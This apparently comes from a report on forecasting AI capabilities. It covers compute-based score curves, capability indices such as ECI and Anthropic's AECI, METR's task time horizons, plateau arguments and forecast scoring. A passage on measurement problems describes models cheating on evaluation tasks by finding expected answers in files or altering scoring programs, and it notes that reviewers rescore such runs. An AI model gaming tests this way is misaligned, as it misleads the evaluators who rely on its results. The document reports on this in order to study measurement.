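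To predict what scores a given amount of pretraining compute can achieve, Zhang and colleagues collected results on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. Models with equal pretraining compute often had very different scores because some developers did much better work after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted an S-curve that 98% of the models at each level of compute should fall below. The curve estimates what a competent developer can achieve, and leaving out the top 2% keeps a few outliers from determining it.

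At 10²⁴ operations, the curve reaches 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark. It reaches 42% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For the backtest, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods by release date, fitted the curve to one period and checked it on the next. If nothing had changed, 98% of the newer models would still fall below the curve. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98%. On MATH, more of the newer models beat the curve than expected, especially in the earliest comparison, and the achievable score at a given level of compute kept rising. IFEval had the same problem to a lesser degree.

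The two benchmarks that drifted, MATH and IFEval, are also the ones that post-training improves most. Base models scored far below the curve on both, though they were already close to it on knowledge tests. Compute therefore poorly predicts the abilities that developers are currently learning to train better, which are often the ones forecasters most want to know about.

The good results on the other four benchmarks also come from a fairly easy test. Most of the periods lasted three months, the models all had open weights, and Zhang and colleagues checked the curve only within the range of compute that the older models had covered. A frontier developer planning a training run larger than any before it would have to extend the curve beyond that range. Taking compute into account reduced the average error in coverage on newer models only from 3.6 percentage points, for a flat line that ignored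 compute, to 2.2.

### Building an index from many benchmarks

A benchmark is useful only while some models are on the steep part of its curve, which often lasts less than two years. Long trends need a way to connect old benchmarks to new ones. Anson Ho and colleagues provide one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, all estimated from published scores:

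score = σ(a × (C − D))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope shows how quickly scores rise as models improve. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope because a model that can do one of them can do most of the others.

This formula can be used to compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark with a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 1, so its capability is 1. A second model scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts its capability two units higher, at 3. It also scores 50% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. If the hard benchmark also has a slope of 1 and a new model tested only on that benchmark scores 73%, the new model's capability is 4, three units above the old model's.

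Ho and colleagues estimated all these numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and models with results on fewer than four benchmarks were excluded. The data don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1.

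On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The capability of the best available model rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The ten strongest models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is equivalent to a little over four months of progress at that rate.

Putting the predicted capability back into the formula gives a forecast score for a particular benchmark. On an invented benchmark with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 3.5, a model at GPT-5's level of 2.65 would score σ(2 × (2.65 − 3.5)), or about 15%. A year of progress at 0.55 units would bring the best model to 3.20 and a score of about 35%, and a second year would bring it to 3.75 and about 62%. The low and high ends of the interval for yearly growth would give scores of 52% and 73% after two years.

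This range is too narrow for a new benchmark because it was calculated as if the difficulty and slope were known. A slope of 4 and a difficulty of 3.075 would also give today's best model a score of 15%, but next year's model would then score 62% instead of 35%, and the one after that about 94%. If every model so far has a low score, both sets of values fit the data almost equally well.

Ho and colleagues suspected that their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. They rated FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, among the hardest benchmarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for a 2026 model, reports that the model scored 98% on it.

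Predicting the index itself has gone better so far. Epoch AI's ECI uses the same method on another scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart on the original scale, so the trend of 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year (confidence interval about 11 to 16). Starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, that trend predicts a best score of about 161 by June 2026, with a range of 159 to 163. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. Most of those ten months came after Ho and colleagues collected their data, so this is a real test of the trend, though over a short period.

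### Current scores and the acceleration of 2024

The scores below are those that Epoch AI listed in early August 2026 for several leading models, with two older ones for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
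| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | August 2026 | 156.4 | 154.6–158.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |

The top four models score within a point and a half of one another, and each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction, so the index can't show which is best.

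A combined index is more useful than a single benchmark for detecting changes in the pace of progress. If scores on one benchmark start rising faster, models may be improving faster, or they may be improving steadily and have reached the range where that benchmark's scores rise most quickly. The index adjusts for difficulty, so a change in its slope is better evidence that the pace has changed.

Epoch AI found such a bend in the best ECI score and dated it to April 2024, after which the score rose about 90% faster. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, five months later, in September. The bend's date is an estimate from a small number of uncertain scores, so the gap isn't strong evidence against reasoning models as the cause. In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and found that the best score rose by 14 points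 a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models.

Epoch AI also backtested eight candidate curves, including a single straight line, two separate lines and several curves that steepen continuously. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions, mainly over the following six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated. The two separate lines predicted best across the three measures that had accelerated, including ECI. But on each one, some of the steepening curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

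Long forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line rising 14 points a year from 162.5 reaches about 204 after three years, whereas a hyperbola, one of the eight candidates, goes to infinity at a finite date. Past scores alone can't rule out the hyperbola, so a forecaster also needs an opinion about what is causing the acceleration.

### Anthropic's index since October 2025

Anthropic's AECI uses internal benchmarks as well as public ones, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the company's method. AECI scores are therefore not interchangeable with Epoch AI's ECI scores, but they cover models outsiders have never seen.

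METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research on 5 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main figures. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR also judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

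The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's analytical choices, such as which models to include and what to assume about how task difficulty varies. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

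The chart is also consistent with a sudden jump. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is more capable than its Opus models. Anthropic calculated that Mythos was 5.8 AECI points above the trend of earlier models, while Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only one point above that trend. Based on the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace hadn't otherwise changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that this was a valid reading until METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

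Scores may have both jumped and started rising faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. METR fitted a slope of about 29 points a year to the recent models, which implies an old slope of about 15. Over the next year, Anthropic's best model would gain about 15 points if there was only a jump, 25 if dprkay's combination is right, and 29 if METR's main analysis is right.

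nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts that this is a new phenomenon. Anthropic's models showed no change of pace in 2024, when reasoning training sped up OpenAI's. Anthropic's own doubling came in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same improvement arriving later. In that case each company sped up once, and the industry's best models are not now improving at four times the old rate.

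Epoch AI's public scores support part of this. Anthropic's models gained about 13 ECI points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5, they gained about 22 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate. If the second period instead ends with Claude Opus 5 in late July, the gain is about 18 points a year, 1.4 times the earlier rate.

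The industry as a whole may have sped up again, but this is less clear, and the scores are too few and too uncertain to establish it. The best score of any developer rose by about 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, and then by about 18 a year until Fable 5 appeared in June 2026. But no model in the list had beaten Fable 5 by early August, and counting those eight weeks lowers the later figure to about 15.

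The cause matters more for a forecast than the exact ratio. If Anthropic was late to adopt a known method, its pace should level off at the new rate and may eventually slow as the method yields smaller gains. If AI systems are speeding up the research, the pace could keep increasing. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that the acceleration was not simply due to faster growth in Anthropic's training compute.

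Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its research are inconclusive. In August the company publicly reported a speedup of less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version of that report was just below two, and it acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Researchers who write code 12 times faster still have to wait for training runs, and many of their ideas still fail.

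The redactions keep outsiders from checking METR's judgment about the cause. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In one quotation that dprkay reproduces, an Anthropic researcher favours an explanation other than AI, but the factor is blacked out. Readers would need to know that factor to choose between METR's account and nostalgebraist's.

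### How much one number leaves out

An index treats ability as a single quantity, so a model that is better at mathematics should be better at everything else by a corresponding amount. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but adopt it for simplicity. To measure the resulting error, they compared each model's actual scores with those the formula predicts. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average, and on those with more than 40, it explained 81%.

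These are good results for such a simple formula, but individual predictions can still be far off. If the scores on a benchmark typically differ from their average by 20 percentage points, a formula that explains 71% of the variation will still typically miss by about 11 points. Errors in real forecasts will tend to be larger, because the formula was checked against the same scores it was fitted to and because a forecaster must also predict the model's capability.

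Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests models on images as well as text, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies have concentrated on different skills. If a developer's last few models all did better on programming tests than their index scores implied, its next one probably will too, and a forecaster can adjust for that.

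Abilities can also improve at different speeds. Epoch AI built one index from mathematics benchmarks alone and another from WeirdML, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. The mathematics index, like ECI, accelerated when reasoning models arrived, but a single straight line fitted the WeirdML index best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

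The measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks harder to check may not have sped up as much. Someone who uses ECI to forecast the quality of a model's legal advice or medical judgment assumes that those skills improve along with its programming.

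The steadiness of the index may also be partly artificial. dprkay points out that researchers design new benchmarks around what current models can and can't do, and that developers train models with benchmarks in mind. Both habits could make the index follow a straight line even if broader ability did not.

The index also becomes very uncertain for the best models once they have saturated the available benchmarks. This is becoming a problem for evaluators. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on abilities relevant to AI research and concluded that these abilities were also getting harder to measure.

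Even an accurate index score can mislead people about ordinary work, which tends to have vaguer goals than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the task lengths that ECI scores imply a model can complete with the lengths OpenAI and Google have measured in their own offices. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the lengths derived from ECI are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

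## Extrapolating the length of tasks that models complete

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in human working time, which is easier for most people to interpret than an index score of 162 because they know roughly what an hour's or a week's work involves. If horizons grow steadily, a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when a model will be able to do a month's work, at least on the kind of task METR tests.

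### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a skilled person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the longer tasks, making a piece of trading software run 30 times as fast, takes about eight hours.

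Each task has to be a single, coherent piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time.

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the model and asks them to work quickly. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person finishes in an hour, another in four and a third gives up, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours.

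METR then connects the model to tools, such as a command line, and has it attempt each task six times. A program scores the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, rescore them where necessary, and check that the model had a large enough token budget.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

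Here α reflects the model's overall ability, and β is how much the left side of the formula falls each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model succeeds in 86% of its runs on 15-minute tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 14% on 16-hour tasks. The left side is then 1.8, 0 and −1.8. Each length is three doublings from the next, so β is 0.6. The 50% horizon is two hours. The 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, because an 80% chance of success requires a left side of 1.39, which is 2.3 doublings (1.39 / 0.6) below two hours. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in real models, whose 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons.

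### The trend from 2019 to 2026

Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic scale, the points lay close to a straight line from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and possibly faster since 2024. The accompanying announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave one to four doublings a year as the range. In it, METR predicted that if the trend continued for another two to four years, AI agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks.

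METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. METR also corrected or removed tasks that were confusing, badly scored or easy to cheat on. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. But the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

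Although the models were the same, the horizons of two old versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% on the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A forecaster therefore shouldn't read much into a 20% change in the doubling time if the tasks also changed.

By then the suite had almost too few hard tasks to measure the best models. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concedes that a forecast made that January was too low and gives the estimate's 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. This interval is too wide to distinguish between doubling times of seven months and 3.6 months. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, so the horizon six months later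 would be 6.5 hours at the slower rate and 11 hours at the faster one, both within the interval.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to it in May, METR noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published a new version with tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

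The original trend line was too slow. At one doubling every seven months, growth from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week would have taken 39 months, until about May 2028. It took at most 21 months, or about 3.2 doublings a year, which is near the top of METR's range of one to four. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that models would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, models would reach it in the summer of 2027 if their horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

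A similar forecast from a separate project, *Think Fast*, was also too low. *Think Fast* measures time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out any reasoning. Its median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already. The estimate is rough because the model nearly saturates the tasks.

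### Tasks that need judgment

Almost all of these results come from tasks that a program can score. The November update also tested judgment that matters for AI research by having models design new evaluations of AI systems and grade philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful and that the models graded the arguments less well than people did.

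Two tests are not much evidence, and neither measures how long a task the models can complete. But the models' weakness at open-ended work is plausible, and it did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tests. Reinforcement learning depends on answers that a developer can check, and it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, so models get far less practice at such decisions. A one-week horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can decide what is worth doing for a week.

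### What the slope implies

If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. The table starts from a horizon of one working week, so each growth factor is also the projected horizon in working weeks.

| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (March 2025 estimate) | 3.3 | 11 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, revised suite) | 6.9 | 48 |
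| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10 | 102 |

After two years the slowest of these trends gives a horizon of eleven weeks, and the fastest gives about two years of full-time work. Even the doubling time in the middle row is uncertain, with METR's 95% confidence interval running from 107 to 161 days, or growth of 4.8 to 10.6 times per year.

An error in today's horizon affects a long forecast less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon is now only half a week, every projection in the table is too high by a factor of two, but with a 3.6-month doubling time, models reach each level just 3.6 months later than predicted. If the doubling time is wrong, the projections get further off every year.

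In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated the trend only six months ahead to set an upper bound on the risk from models still in development, assuming the trend did not break. Over six months, the horizon grows 1.8 times at the slowest rate in the table and 3.2 times at the fastest, so the choice of rate changes the result by less than a factor of two.

### What a 50% horizon says about reliability

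A model with a two-hour horizon may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around the model's horizon on the original suite. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

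This limits how much a user can gain by trying again. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, a second attempt would raise its success rate from 50% to 75%. If it had an even chance only on the variable third, a second attempt would raise the rate to about 58%, and further attempts could not raise it above 67%. The user may not know in advance which tasks GPT-5 will always fail, and may not notice a failure afterwards without an automatic scorer.

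Many jobs need a success rate well above 50%. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, as it usually is, a model with a 50% horizon of one week has an 80% horizon of about one working day. For the earlier example of a model with a two-hour horizon, the same curve gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If 2% of the tasks in a suite are impossible to pass, no model can reach 99% on it at any length.

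METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a rate similar to the others. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 36 seconds to two hours in a little over two years. A horizon counts all failures equally, whether the model gives up with an error message or deletes the files it was supposed to repair.

### How the measurement breaks down

Long tasks are scarce, and the January suite has only 31 that take eight hours or more. Suppose one model succeeds on 15 of them and another, with slightly better luck, succeeds on 18. If these tasks alone determined where the curve crossed 50%, and β were 0.6 as before, the three extra successes would make the second model's horizon almost 60% longer, equivalent to more than two months of progress at the recent pace.

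More long tasks would help, but timing people on them takes a lot of time. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Having four people attempt each of 31 week-long tasks would take about 5,000 hours, and many of the attempts would fail. In the original HCAST suite, which supplied most of the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on five of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

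*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these problems matter. METR's analysis treats each human time as exact. Including the uncertainty in these times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that many people fail are harder than the successful attempts' times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

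The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is reassuring for forecasters, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change the doubling time. But METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data. If so, the recorded times for harder tasks would be too short compared with those for easier ones. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than METR's estimate.

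Cheating has the opposite effect, because a model that finds the expected answer in a file or alters the scoring program appears to have done work it hasn't done. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, then has several people review them. Undetected cheating matters most on long tasks, where honest successes are rare. In the earlier example, if cheating raised the success rate on 16-hour tasks from 14% to 24%, a straight line through the three points would put the horizon at about 2.7 hours instead of two.

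Length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. One task may take a person all day because there is a lot to read, and another because it requires an unusual idea. The first may be much easier for a model. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks.

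They found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

Models crossed this easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. Some of the growth in those two years therefore required less improvement than the chart suggests. Horizons have since kept doubling at least as fast through a harder stretch, so the easy one can't explain the whole trend, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential. Forecasts could still be wrong if another easy or difficult stretch lies among tasks that take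 several weeks, where there is very little data.

The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR's task lengths are closer to the contractors' times, since the people it times start each task without any background on it. By the same ratio, a task that METR measures at 40 hours might take an experienced employee two to eight hours.

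Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness common in real work, such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a forecast for one occupation needs its own starting point.

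### The argument for a plateau

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) argues that METR's data fit a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper fits a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A sigmoid rises fastest at its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, and the paper dates that point to 6 June 2025.

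Their sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured the errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons. When errors are measured in minutes, the longest horizons determine almost all of the total. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 20% adds 1,156 to the sum of squared errors, while missing a 5-minute horizon by 20% adds only 1. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

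The simple sigmoid's prediction was wrong. The best models around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes on the original suite, so the sigmoid's ceiling must be about twice that, or a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, exceeded that ceiling even at the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours. The one-week horizon reported in November is about 12 times the ceiling.

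Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated curve, the product of two sigmoids, one for base models' ability and the other for reasoning. This product can look exponential for a long time if one technology starts growing quickly as the other levels off. They estimated that base models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so by these estimates horizons should soon have stopped growing.

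The November update shows no sign of this. At the reported pace, horizons would have grown by a factor of about 2.6 in the five months after June. However, METR's last measurement before June came with the warning about horizons above 16 hours, so the comparison has no firm starting level and the evidence is weaker than it looks.

Ge and colleagues' reasoning about causes has held up better than the dates they gave. They argued that exponential growth lasts only as long as new breakthroughs replace exhausted ones, and they thought base models had stopped supplying new breakthroughs. OpenAI's pretraining loss then began to fall much faster in early 2026, which is the kind of renewed progress their argument requires for growth to continue. They presented their work as showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible.

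METR objects to sigmoids because nobody can locate the ceiling from the early part of the curve. When the horizon is 10 hours, a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1,000 hours is 1% below a pure exponential, and one with a ceiling of 10,000 hours is 0.1% below. These differences are too small to detect with measurements that are uncertain by a factor of two or more. METR's data therefore can't rule out a plateau at 1,000 hours, and a forecaster who expects or dismisses one needs other evidence.

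### Converting an index score into a horizon

A capability index can provide a second estimate of the horizon when there are too few long tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes a formula for converting its capability scores, C, into METR's horizons in minutes:

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

Ho and colleagues fitted a relationship between capability scores and time horizons to about 60% of the models that had both measurements, and checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The predicted horizon is 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability score of 1.60, and 181 minutes for GPT-5, which has a score of 2.65. The GPT-5 prediction falls between METR's original estimate of 138 minutes and its revised estimate of 214.

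Ho and colleagues write that their trend of 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of around five months, but their formula gives about 4.1 months, a figure that also appears in a footnote of the same paper. A rise of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6. Five months matches the slow end of their confidence interval, 0.45 units a year, and the fast end, 0.67, gives 3.4 months. Over two years, a five-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 28 and a 4.1-month one by 58, so a forecaster who used the five-month figure would predict about half the horizon that the formula implies.

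The formula also works with the ECI. One ECI point equals about 0.042 of the original units, so each additional point lengthens the horizon by about 17%. Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 in June 2026 converts to a horizon of about 21 hours. Uncertainty in the score alone gives a range of 13 to 35 hours, and the true range is wider because the formula comes from models with much shorter horizons. Still, a 21-hour horizon in June is consistent with a horizon of one working week by late autumn.

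A 3.6-month doubling time for task length corresponds to about 15 ECI points a year, close to the index's actual pace since reasoning models arrived. A seven-month doubling time corresponds to only about 8 points a year. The index therefore supports the faster trend, but this confirmation is not fully independent because both measures rely on programming and other tasks with checkable answers.

The gap Naam found between these converted horizons and the ones measured inside OpenAI and Google matters less if it is constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon for ordinary work at OpenAI would trail the test horizon by about 18 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will grow, and a forecast for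 ordinary work will need a slower growth rate as well as a lower starting point.

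## Using expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and timeline models

Forecasters can extrapolate trends in loss, benchmark scores and time horizons, but they have to decide which part of a trend to extrapolate from. Some important questions, such as how much a new ability would raise the risk of an epidemic, have no trend to extrapolate. Forecasters therefore also collect people's judgments through surveys and tournaments, or build models whose inputs are partly guesses.

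### Writing a question that has an answer

Suppose a survey asks whether AI will be able to do a software engineer's job by 2028. Two people could look at the same model in 2028 and disagree about the answer. A better question names a test, a date, the elicitation rules and a judge. One such question is "By 30 April 2027, will METR report a 50% time horizon of at least 80 hours for any model, using its November 2026 tasks?" METR is the judge, and its usual procedure fixes the model's tools and number of attempts. The question should also state what happens if METR publishes nothing by then.

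Naming the version of the test also matters. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 48 minutes on METR's original tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised ones, so the answer to a question about whether it had reached five hours would have depended on which tasks were used.

If no test exists for a forecast outcome, a group of people can judge whether it has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public. In spring 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the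 cost of human labour. AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it has. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, expected it in 2050.

Forecasts can be misread when panellists are asked to predict their own panel's judgement. In an earlier wave, the institute asked what percentage of panellists would pick "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But if every panellist expected 23% of the panel to pick "rapid", they would all be nearly certain that most of the panel would choose a different description. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its launch post,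 *Introducing LEAP*.

### Scoring the answers

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score:

score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)², or 0.81, and a forecast of 40% scores 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

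Under this formula, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 from saying 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 from saying 10% to look more decisive.

Forecasting scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. For 16 US Senate races in November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports an average score of 0.086 for its forecasters and 0.101 for the betting site Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. Most Senate races have a clear favourite, so low scores are easy to get. The same people could score far worse on questions about AI benchmarks even if their forecasting skill had not changed.

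### What AI researchers expected

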